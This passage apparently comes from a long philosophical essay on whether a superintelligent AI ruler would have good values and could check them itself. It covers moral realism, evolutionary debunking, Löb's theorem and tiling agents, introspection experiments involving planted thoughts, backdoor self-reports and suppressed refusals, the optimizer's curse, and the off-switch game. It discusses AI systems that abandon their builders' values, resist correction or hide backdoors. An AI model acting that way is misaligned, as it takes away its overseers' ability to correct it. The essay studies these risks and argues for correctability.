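4. The designers' goals are connected in turn to other people's. The AI ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as copying a paperclip of one exact alloy, shape and size.

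The third step is the hardest to accept, because people can understand where their desires came from without adopting the purpose that would make sense of them. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and couples who know this still use contraception. An AI might likewise understand exactly why its builders wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons. Coherence also does not guarantee kindness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to a similar argument that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering. But Petersen's starting point seems right. A system whose goal is still vague has less to protect, and what it learns while making the goal precise could affect which goal it settles on.

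### Whether moral reasons move a rational agent

Häggström grants that most of his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would make it act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He also admits that his case against it is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of any kind.

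Moral realists argue that reasons can create new desires as well as serve existing ones. Someone who sees that pain on a Tuesday will hurt as much as pain on a Wednesday has a reason to avoid both, and if they are rational they will want to, whatever they wanted before. Other people's pain may give them a reason in the same way. On this view, the ruler would not judge other goals only by its present one, because seeing why another goal was better would already have made the ruler want to pursue it.

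One form of moral internalism holds that moral judgements necessarily motivate the person who makes them. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

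Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a system says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

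A strong internalist therefore holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and be wholly unmoved. On this view, a system that seems to do so has failed to grasp what is good. Dung's reply shows that skill at prediction and planning might never give it that grasp. A realist can answer that general reasoning would supply it, as it supplies knowledge of mathematics, but the transfer argument would then need an even stronger claim, that skill with facts brings both moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it.

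### A system built to pursue whatever is good

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting one possibility between an agent that keeps whatever goal it has and one that always finds the right goal. The agent's goals might change as it reflects and settle at one of several resting points, depending on where they started. Its builders would then need to choose a good starting point.

One candidate is the goal of doing what is good, whatever that turns out to be. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip machine could not discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that the final goal of such a machine was always to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure, so paperclips themselves were never its final goal. Such a machine changes its aims when it learns because doing so serves the goal it already has.

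Petersen describes a more detailed version that Bostrom based on work by Daniel Dewey. The system assigns a probability to each of many possible sets of values, much as a ruler maximizing expected choiceworthiness would, and revises those probabilities as it learns.

Suppose the ruler considers two sets of values. The first scores releasing the ageing treatment at 10 and withholding it at 0, and the second does the reverse. If the ruler gives the first an 80% chance of being right, release is worth 8 and withholding 2. If further study lowers that chance to 30%, release is worth 3 and withholding 7, so the ruler reverses its policy. (This assumes that the two sets of values share a scale.)

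The ruler also needs a rule for deciding what counts as evidence that a set of values is right. Petersen says it is a mystery how anyone could specify such a rule in detail. The choice matters because the ruler would study something different under each reading of "good".

| How the ruler reads "good" | What it studies | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What most people approve of now | Public opinion | It learns popular mistakes very accurately |
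| What people would want after reflection | How their views would develop | Different ways of reflecting may give different answers |
| What is good whatever anyone thinks | Moral arguments | There may be no such truths to find |

More intelligence would make the ruler better at applying its interpretation of its goal, but would not replace a bad interpretation. Suppose the builders wanted it to do what people would approve of after reflection, but it acquired the goal of doing what they approve of now. It might discover the mistake and understand what the builders had intended. But if it changed its interpretation, it would do fewer things that people approve of now, so its current goal would give it a reason to refuse. Telling it to do whatever the builders meant would help only if it interpreted "meant" correctly.

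This approach still requires much less of the builders than writing down all the right values. They would need an interpretation of "good" accurate enough for what the ruler learned to move it toward the right values, but they would not need to know how many people should be born or how to weigh a long life against a new one. A ruler that was unsure which values were right might also have some reason to let people correct it.

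### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect intelligence to bring good motives. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly in Britain. In the five main studies, participants read about either an AI or a man. In the last three of these, the researchers told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which gave them no reason to expect kindness.

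These three studies also distinguished moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. In one study, the agent's described intelligence (high or low) had a very large effect on ratings of its moral competence (partial η² = 0.50) and a smaller but still large effect on ratings of its moral motivation (0.16). Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors.

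In the final study, 365 people read about a breakthrough that made Tom or OmegaAI superintelligent and rated how much this would change other traits. The table gives Cohen's d, which is the average expected increase divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A value of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

| Trait | Expected increase for the AI | Expected increase for the human |
|---|---|---|
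| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The expectation about competence is reasonable, since a more capable system should understand moral norms better. Bostrom, Häggström and Dung give reasons to doubt the expectation about motivation. People had the same expectation of Tom, so they may be applying to machines a habit they learned from judging one another. They also expected the machine to become more dangerous, though the results on danger varied between studies, so they were not simply judging a clever machine favourably in every respect. All the studies used short descriptions of imaginary agents, and people might respond differently to an AI they had dealt with.

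The studies measure what people believe, so they cannot show whether intelligence improves motives. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements today, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They worry that people who credit the models' intelligence instead will see less need for that training, and that the belief that intelligence improves motives will become less accurate as a result.

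## Whether a system can check its own values from the inside

A superintelligent ruler would have to find a mistaken value before correcting it. It could examine its own reasoning in far more detail than any person can, but it would have to judge each of its values by others it already holds. Theorems about what a system can prove about itself would limit any mathematical guarantee that its reasoning was sound. It might also be wrong about what its values are, and solving any one of these three problems would not solve the other two.

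### Testing values with other values

The citizen who put extending lives above creating new ones weakened that principle because it would have let humanity end. The ruler could test its own values the same way, but this test works only if the ruler is right that humanity should continue. The ruler could test that belief against another value, but that value would need testing too.

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that this circle is a serious problem for moral realists because of where human values came from. Natural selection favoured creatures that wanted to survive, looked after their young and returned favours, and people nearly everywhere think they have reason to do these things. If humans had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, men might often feel that killing other men's children was called for. On her account,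 selection shaped basic tendencies that people partly share with chimpanzees, and these tendencies shaped people's considered judgements. She does not claim that anyone inherits a finished moral opinion.

A moral realist has to say how the evolution of our values relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could match the truth only by luck. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation, which does not require moral truths, is better. Parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct.

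An optimist about superintelligence will object that people reflect on their inherited tendencies and reject some of them, and that a more intelligent being could reflect much further. Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed human values, but denies that it could bring them closer to an independent truth. To reflect on a value is to assess it in terms of other values, and if evolution contaminated all of them, the values used to make the assessment are contaminated too. More intelligence would only make the reasoner faster at assessing values by these contaminated standards.

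Street finds it absurd to conclude that most of our values are wrong, so she concludes instead that realism about value is false. If what is good depends on what people value, there are no independent facts about value for evolution to have led us away from.

### Whether the argument proves too much

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the philosopher Katia Vavova replies that nothing could pass the test this argument seems to require. If people must show that their moral beliefs are reliable without relying on any of them, then by the same standard they must show that perception is reliable without relying on anything they have learned through their senses. That would rule out all of science, including the theory of evolution on which Street's argument depends.

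Vavova therefore thinks that Street must give people good reason to think their values are wrong, not just show that they lack independent reason to think their values are right. This requires showing that the beliefs evolution favoured differ from the true ones. Racism is one natural example, because suspicion of people who look different may once have helped our ancestors survive, yet racial discrimination is wrong. But that example relies on a moral belief. Someone who has set aside every moral belief has no idea what morality requires, and so cannot say that evolution led people away from it.

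This is a good reply to the claim that science has shown all our values to be mistaken, but it gives much less support to the values themselves. A ruler that cared only about paperclips could also point out that nobody had shown its values to be wrong without assuming other values. The reply entitles a reasoner to start from the values it already has, but doesn't show that those values are good ones to start from.

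Narrower debunking arguments avoid Vavova's objection because they leave most values in place. If the ruler finds that its liking for eighty-year lives came entirely from books by people who expected to live about that long, it can keep its concern for people's happiness and ask whether the eighty-year ideal still makes sense. A superintelligence could trace the origins of its values much more thoroughly than people can and might find many faults of this kind, but it could not check all its values this way at once.

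### Why there is no moral thermometer

Vavova points out that we can test our eyes against our ears, as long as we don't doubt all the senses at once. This works because the senses fail in different ways. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer can settle the matter because it depends on the expansion of a liquid rather than on nerves, and people can test it by using it to predict when water will freeze. The water's temperature affects both the hands and the thermometer, which explains why they usually agree.

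A moral counterpart would be a second source of evidence about values that did not share the faults of the first. One candidate is abstract reasoning, which could check feelings about particular cases. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for impartial concern for everyone. They suggest that natural selection would not have favored a belief in universal benevolence, so people who hold it may have reached it by reasoning. But a belief can be useless for survival and still be false. Street would add that the reasoning began from values that evolution had already influenced.

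Whether an instrument could measure moral facts, as a thermometer measures temperature, depends on metaethics. Some realists think that moral facts do not cause anything. If so, moral facts cannot explain why two ways of judging agree in the way that water's temperature explains why touch and a thermometer agree. Other realists identify moral facts with natural ones, perhaps facts about what makes lives go well, and these could in principle affect an instrument. People would still have to know some of the answers before they could tell whether the instrument was measuring the right thing. If the standard is idealized values, the ruling system has a better test available. It can predict what some of its subjects will conclude after a long period of reflection, let them reflect, and compare their conclusions with its prediction. It would still need another way to decide which conditions of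 reflection to trust.

### Why an agent cannot think it is reliably wrong

A system could also consider how often its judgements are wrong. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes unreliable judges from anti-reliable ones. An unreliable judge does not track the truth very well and should become less confident, while an anti-reliable judge is wrong more often than right and needs a more drastic response. Someone who learned that 80% of their answers to yes-or-no questions were wrong could reverse them all and expect to be right 80% of the time. They would then no longer think of themselves as anti-reliable.

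The Brier score makes the point precise. If the ruler gives a probability of p to "yes", its own expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This expected score is never more than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. So an agent that has coherent probabilities and knows what they are cannot expect to do worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. Egan and Elga prove bounds of this kind on how mistaken an agent can reasonably think it is.

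The limit is weaker when there are more than two answers. Suppose the ruler must decide how many births a year would be best. It could coherently think that its answer was almost certainly wrong and still have no better one. If it learned that eight million was wrong, it still wouldn't know whether to allow nine million or ninety million. Many questions about values are like this, so a ruler can be quite sure that it has made mistakes without being able to correct them.

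The limit also assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, imagines psychologists telling him that, like most people, he probably has a secret confidence of about one in 10,000 that he is the Messiah. Even if he does, he thinks the real chance is below one in a million. He would then be disagreeing with a belief he might hold, which seems rational. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, likewise argues that real people can sometimes be more rational for counting themselves as anti-experts. So a ruler might learn from others that it had a value it would reject, provided it did not already know it had that value.

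### What debunking arguments could do to an AI

People shape an AI system's values by choosing its training text and rewarding some answers over others. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, expect a sufficiently capable AI to notice that this process was not designed purely to track the truth. They compare the discovery to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true, but you would no longer have good reason to hold it.

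An AI that followed such arguments correctly might fix mistakes it inherited from people, but one that followed them badly might discard values its builders had carefully tested, especially if it first encountered the arguments after its release. For example, it might reject racism as a leftover of tribal life, and then reject special concern for friends and family on the same grounds. Dale and Saad also worry that an AI would seek out arguments for replacing its values with ones easier to satisfy.

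Trying to keep debunking arguments from an AI would probably fail, because it could work them out from information about evolution and its own training. Dale and Saad recommend building systems that err toward changing their values too little, and letting people correct them. They argue that a correct response to debunking arguments would not make a dangerous AI safe, while an incorrect one could make a safe AI dangerous. This is sensible if the AI starts with tolerable values. If it starts with bad ones, it would tend to keep them, and fixing them would depend on the people able to correct it.

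### What a system can prove about itself

A ruler might want a mathematical proof that its reasoning was sound. Three theorems limit what such a proof could achieve. They apply to formal systems, which have precise axioms and rules that a computer can check.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, a result now called his second incompleteness theorem. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction.

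Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If such a system can prove, for some statement P, that "if this system proves P, then P is true", then it can also prove P itself. The system therefore cannot endorse its own proofs in general, but only for statements it can already prove.

Gödel's result follows quickly from Löb's. Suppose a system could prove its own consistency. It could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so, trivially, that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

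Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no general method can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it has some particular kind of behaviour. Suppose a method could determine whether any given program would ever release the ageing treatment. Someone could take any other program, add "and then release the treatment" to the end, and use the method to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do that for every program.

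### Whether an agent could approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that Löb's theorem creates for an AI that builds improved versions of itself. An agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better agent, which creates another, and so on. The original agent needs some reason to trust that its successors will keep its goals. Suppose the original agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.

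1. The ruler considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
2. It cannot examine every action in advance, because the successor will meet situations that the ruler has not foreseen.
3. It can prove that the successor will act only when T proves that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it also needs to prove that whatever T proves safe is safe.
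5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe.

The ruler therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The same difficulty arises when it considers leaving decisions to its future self, even though it has no particular reason to think T is unsound.

The ruler could approve a successor that used a weaker system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. Logicians have found ways to continue such a chain indefinitely, but these have technical drawbacks. The ruler could instead check each of the successor's proofs before letting it act, but would lose much of the benefit of having a faster successor.

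A more promising approach is to stop demanding proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Their method treats each probability as a price. If a statement's probability is 70%, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true. The prices must change over time so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Any pattern in the reasoner's mistakes that such a trader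 could exploit must therefore eventually disappear.

A reasoner of this kind comes to trust itself in a useful sense. Roughly, if it learns that its future self will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more now. It also becomes confident that no proof up to some enormous length derives a contradiction from its axioms, though it never becomes certain that no proof of any length does. This is consistent with Gödel's and Löb's theorems because the reasoner has not proved that it is sound. The method is much too slow to use, and its guarantees apply in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that is.

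An AI could still be verified despite these theorems, though they are sometimes taken to show otherwise. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can write a particular program so that it is easy to check. In 2009, for example, researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Large neural networks are far harder to verify, mainly because of two obstacles unrelated to Gödel's theorems. Nobody has a precise specification of good behaviour or a manageable description of how the networks produce their behaviour.

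Even a successful proof would leave the ruler's main question open. The ruler could prove that its licensing program would never permit more than eight million births a year, but not that eight million was the right limit. A proof of consistency would not rule out terrible values either, since "allow no births" is a consistent policy. If the ruler's goal is mistaken, a proof that every successor will keep that goal would show that the mistake will persist.

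### Whether language models can report their own dispositions

A ruler also needs to know what its values are before it can assess them. Psychologists have found that people often do not know why they act as they do and invent plausible explanations. An AI might do the same. The tests of AI models showed that a model can favor lives in some countries over others when it makes choices, and deny this when asked.

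Early research suggested that models have some knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained language models to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same information about the first, but only on simple tasks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the model may have made its prediction simply by running through the situation and generating a response. A person can likewise predict what they would choose from a menu without knowing anything about why they have those tastes.

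Betley and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge of values in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained some models on examples of risky economic choices, without ever describing the choices as risky, and others on examples of insecure code. When asked about themselves, the first group described themselves as inclined to take risks, and the second described the code they wrote as insecure. Some models could also identify that they had a backdoor, meaning unusual behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, but they generally could not state the trigger.

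In another experiment Singh and colleagues discuss, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a problem. The models reported the weights accurately, though they had no obvious way to infer them from general knowledge. These results are the most encouraging for a ruler that wants to know its own priorities. But the researchers had recently trained the models to have one clear disposition. A ruler would have to report thousands of values that had developed together and might conflict, and nobody would have a list of the correct answers.

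### Detecting a planted thought

It is hard to tell from conversation alone whether a model is examining itself or only describing what an AI would be likely to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by changing the model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. Lindsey found the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust" by asking Claude to talk about the word and subtracting the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to Claude's activity while Claude answered a question about whether anyone had planted a thought.

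An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought, identified it correctly, and did so before the word appeared in its reply. If the word had already appeared, the model might have learned about the thought by reading its own reply. With the thought planted at the best strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought.

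A system's alarms about tampering with its values can be much more informative than its silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has tampered with them, and that the system notices tampering 20% of the time when it has occurred and never raises a false alarm. An alarm would then prove tampering, but a report that all is well would lower the chance of it only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

In one failure, with the pattern for "ocean" in place, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Detection also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the planted thought.

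In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also added a representation of the word to the model's earlier internal activity, the model answered that it had intended the word. This is some evidence that models use their earlier internal states to answer such questions. It is also worrying for an AI ruler, because it suggests that a value someone had planted deeply enough could seem to the ruler to be its own.

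Later researchers found that the 20% figure depends heavily on a model's training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that in an open-weight model, signs of detection appeared in the middle of the network and faded before the model answered. It also describes an experiment in which other researchers suppressed a model's tendency to refuse requests. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models did much better when Rivera and Africa briefly trained them for the task and then tested them on new concepts.

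| Experiment | Planted thoughts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, all correctly identified | None in 100 trials |
| Before suppressing refusals | 10.8% | 0% |
| After suppressing refusals | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Rivera and Africa, after training for the task | Up to 95.5%, with 71.2% correctly identified | 0% |

Detecting a planted thought is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on two open-weight models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The models often detected that something had happened, with no false alarms in 80 trials, but then named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". A system with this ability might detect that something had interfered with its values without being able to identify which ones.

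Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect even this much. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but included written instructions telling it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, yet they often reported these instructions as planted thoughts. Even when "someone manipulated the text" was one of the available answers, they could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from manipulated internal activity. The models may therefore have been responding to anything unusual.

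The same team re-examined an experiment in which models had seemed to learn to predict measurements of their own internal activity. A simple program given only the input text did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the measurements so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common answer. Singh and colleagues argue that a correct report does not show how the model arrived at it. They do not claim that models cannot introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

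A general alarm for anything unusual would still help if someone suddenly tampered with the ruler, but it would be little use against a mistake the ruler had learned in training. The experiments compare a model's normal state with an altered one. If a ruler had always given too little weight to future people, that mistake would be part of its normal state. Better introspection might let the ruler report that weight exactly, but it would still need another way to find out that the weight was too low.

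### What outsiders can add

Other people, differently built AIs and records of past mistakes can reveal faults that a system would miss by itself. Researchers can compare what an AI reports about its values with its choices and its internal activity. Historians can look for patterns in the moral mistakes of earlier societies. For example, people have often discounted the interests of those who could not complain, especially when doing so was profitable. A ruler that knew this could take the most care in checking how it treats those who cannot complain. It would have to assume that some past changes in moral opinion were improvements, but this is a much smaller assumption than assuming that its present values are right.

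Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different training, moral theories and views about evidence, and letting it act only when most or all of them agree. An argument that misled one member might then fail to convince the rest. As a test, they suggest giving three AIs false evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The AIs would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament would do nothing if even one refused.

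Dale and Saad acknowledge that this arrangement is safest when doing nothing is safe. In the ageing case, doing nothing might not be safe, because a parliament that kept disagreeing about the treatment would in effect be choosing to let people keep dying of old age.

Outsiders also help only if they do not share the fault. Members of the parliament could hold different moral theories and still have learned from the same writing, so their errors might be correlated, as the errors of other AI judges seem to be. Asking the public would not necessarily help, because the public wrote much of what the AIs had read. Everyone who had ever thought about long lives would have expected to die by about 100, and any comfort they had found in that limit would be in their books. If that comfort had distorted their view of how long a life should be, the ruler, the parliament and the voters might all make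 the same mistake and take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

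## When a small remaining error is still too large

A mistake that the ruler, its advisers and the voters all shared could go unnoticed for a very long time. Even if such mistakes are rare, the remaining error is not necessarily negligible, because the expected harm also depends on how much damage each one does, how many decisions the ruler makes, and how long a mistake lasts before someone corrects it.

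### Expected cost and the time to correction

If a mistaken policy does the same amount of harm each year until someone corrects it, then

expected cost = chance of the mistake × harm per year × years until correction

Suppose an elected government has a 5% chance of setting a limit on births that would do 1 unit of harm a year. Voters would overturn the limit after 10 years. A superintelligent ruler has only a 0.5% chance of setting the same limit, but if nobody can correct the ruler, the limit stays for 1,000 years.

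| Who decides | Chance of the mistake | Years until correction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ruler that nobody can correct | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Ruler that people can correct | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |

The uncorrectable ruler is ten times less likely than the government to make the mistake, but its expected harm is ten times as high. It would do better than the government only if its mistakes lasted less than 100 years. These figures are calculated without discounting future harm. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the expected harms would be almost equal, so the comparison itself depends on a value judgement.

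The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If the ruler makes 200 decisions like this one, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a lasting mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

One of the main arguments for democracy in *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is that it corrects errors. Voters may know too little to choose the best policy, but they can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, because people will be less sure which policies are good, and because bad policies could last longer, for example under long-lived dictators. Their argument is persuasive for harms that voters feel. But if a limit on births harms anyone, the victims may be people who never exist and so never vote, and an elected government might keep the limit as long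 as the ruler would.

Some safeguards may also stop working under a superintelligence. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have comparable minds. Courts, auditors and voters normally fail for different reasons, but they could all fail together if nobody understood the ruler's plans.

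### Why a wider search can find the ruler's mistakes

A superintelligence would consider far more plans than people do. It would overrate some and underrate others, and the plan that looked best would tend to be one it had overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

"The Optimizer's Curse" uses three options in its simplest example, all with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short by that much. With 10 equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and with 1,000 options, by about 3.2. A ruler that searches more widely without judging each plan more accurately will therefore overrate its choice by more.

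The disappointment is smaller when some options really are better than others. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option comes out on top 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These figures come from a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007 after learning of an error in their simulation. Their original paper had given disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05.

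A wide search can still be worthwhile. Suppose the true values of the available plans and the ruler's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best out of 10 then has an average estimated value of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. Out of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The wider search roughly doubles both the average true value of the chosen plan and the average amount by which the ruler overestimates it.

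Considering more plans can make things worse if the ruler badly misjudges a few unusual ones. Suppose it overrates one plan in 10,000 so much that it would choose that plan over any sound one. The plan might keep people alive for 1,000 years in a condition that the ruler wrongly counts as healthy. If the ruler considers 10 plans, there is a 0.1% chance that it will find such a plan. If it considers 100,000, it will almost certainly find one and choose it, even though it is no worse at judging each plan than before.

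The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind:

corrected value = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, k is 1/2. When the average plan is worth 0, an estimate of 4.6 then becomes 2.3. After this correction, the ruler no longer expects to be disappointed. The correction can also change which plan it chooses if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose it estimates a new policy at 6 with a k of 1/4, and a familiar policy at 3 with a k of 3/4. The corrected values are 1.5 and 2.25, so it should choose the familiar policy.

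To make this correction, the ruler has to know how good such plans are on average, how much their true values vary, and how large its own errors are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the correction fails if the ruler's assumptions about the true values are wrong. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate some of these quantities from the whole set of plans. But the ruler can't tell from the spread of its estimates alone how much of that spread comes from error. A company can measure its errors by comparing the profits it predicted from past projects with the profits it made, but nobody can check the ruler's estimate of what a new life is worth in this way.

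### How one mistake can spoil the rest

A small error may also lead to a large loss of value if a society has to get many things right at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If there are ten factors and each is at 90% of its best possible level, the future has only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the best possible value. If its value were the average of the factors instead, it would have 90%.

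One very low factor can make the product very low. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. They compare this to someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain.

The people affected might never notice such a mistake, because they might be perfectly content. For total utilitarians, a world with a few very long lives could miss most of its possible value if each extra century adds less to a life than the one before. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so a world full of short, happy lives could be worse than an empty one.

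Moral views differ on how much a small mistake matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if many do. Total utilitarianism is fussy because it sets no upper limit on value. On this view, a future achieves most of the possible value only if people use most of the resources within reach in nearly the best way.

Views that put an upper limit on value can be more easygoing, because improvements add little once a future is close to the limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these views are fussy too. Some count good and bad things separately, with a limit on how much the good can add. Suppose one star system full of happy people gets halfway to that limit, and bad things count at least as heavily as good ones. Then in a civilization spread over 10²² stars, one star system's worth of suffering would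 cancel half of the greatest possible value.

The remaining easygoing views subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, and count only the difference humanity makes to the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible, partly because they imply that adding one happy star system to a vast, evenly balanced mixture of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

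Many people hold a less formal version of the easygoing view, on which a world where everyone is free, healthy and happy is about as good as a world can be. If they are right, a ruler that misjudged the ideal number of births might lose very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. It implies that many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, would be worse than a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who finds this absurd has some reason to reject the fussy views.

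The product model also measures the future against the best one possible. A future with even 35% of that value could be far better than anything people would achieve without the ruler.

### The cost of refusing a better judge

The alternative to a fallible superintelligence is government by people, who make more mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the beginning of agriculture most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. These practices came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a lack of resources, and even their victims often did not recognize them as wrong. Today people raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

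People do not always correct their moral mistakes within ten years. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years. If the elected government's mistake also lasted 1,000 years, its expected harm would be 50, ten times the uncorrectable ruler's.

Waiting also does harm. With a stable population, the ageing treatment would cut deaths from about 100 million a year to about 8 million. If the ruler would be right to release it today, but a human government would take ten years to agree, the delay would cause about 920 million additional deaths.

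These are strong reasons to listen to a better judge but weaker reasons to give up the power to correct it, because the expected loss in the table is lowest when people can correct the ruler. But people who make more mistakes will also make more mistaken corrections, and they might block a treatment that would have saved hundreds of millions of lives. A good arrangement would let them correct the ruler's mistakes without too often overruling it when it was right.

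### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have a reason to let someone switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

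Let U be the action's value to the person, and let being switched off have value 0. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting is at least as good as either of the robot's other choices.

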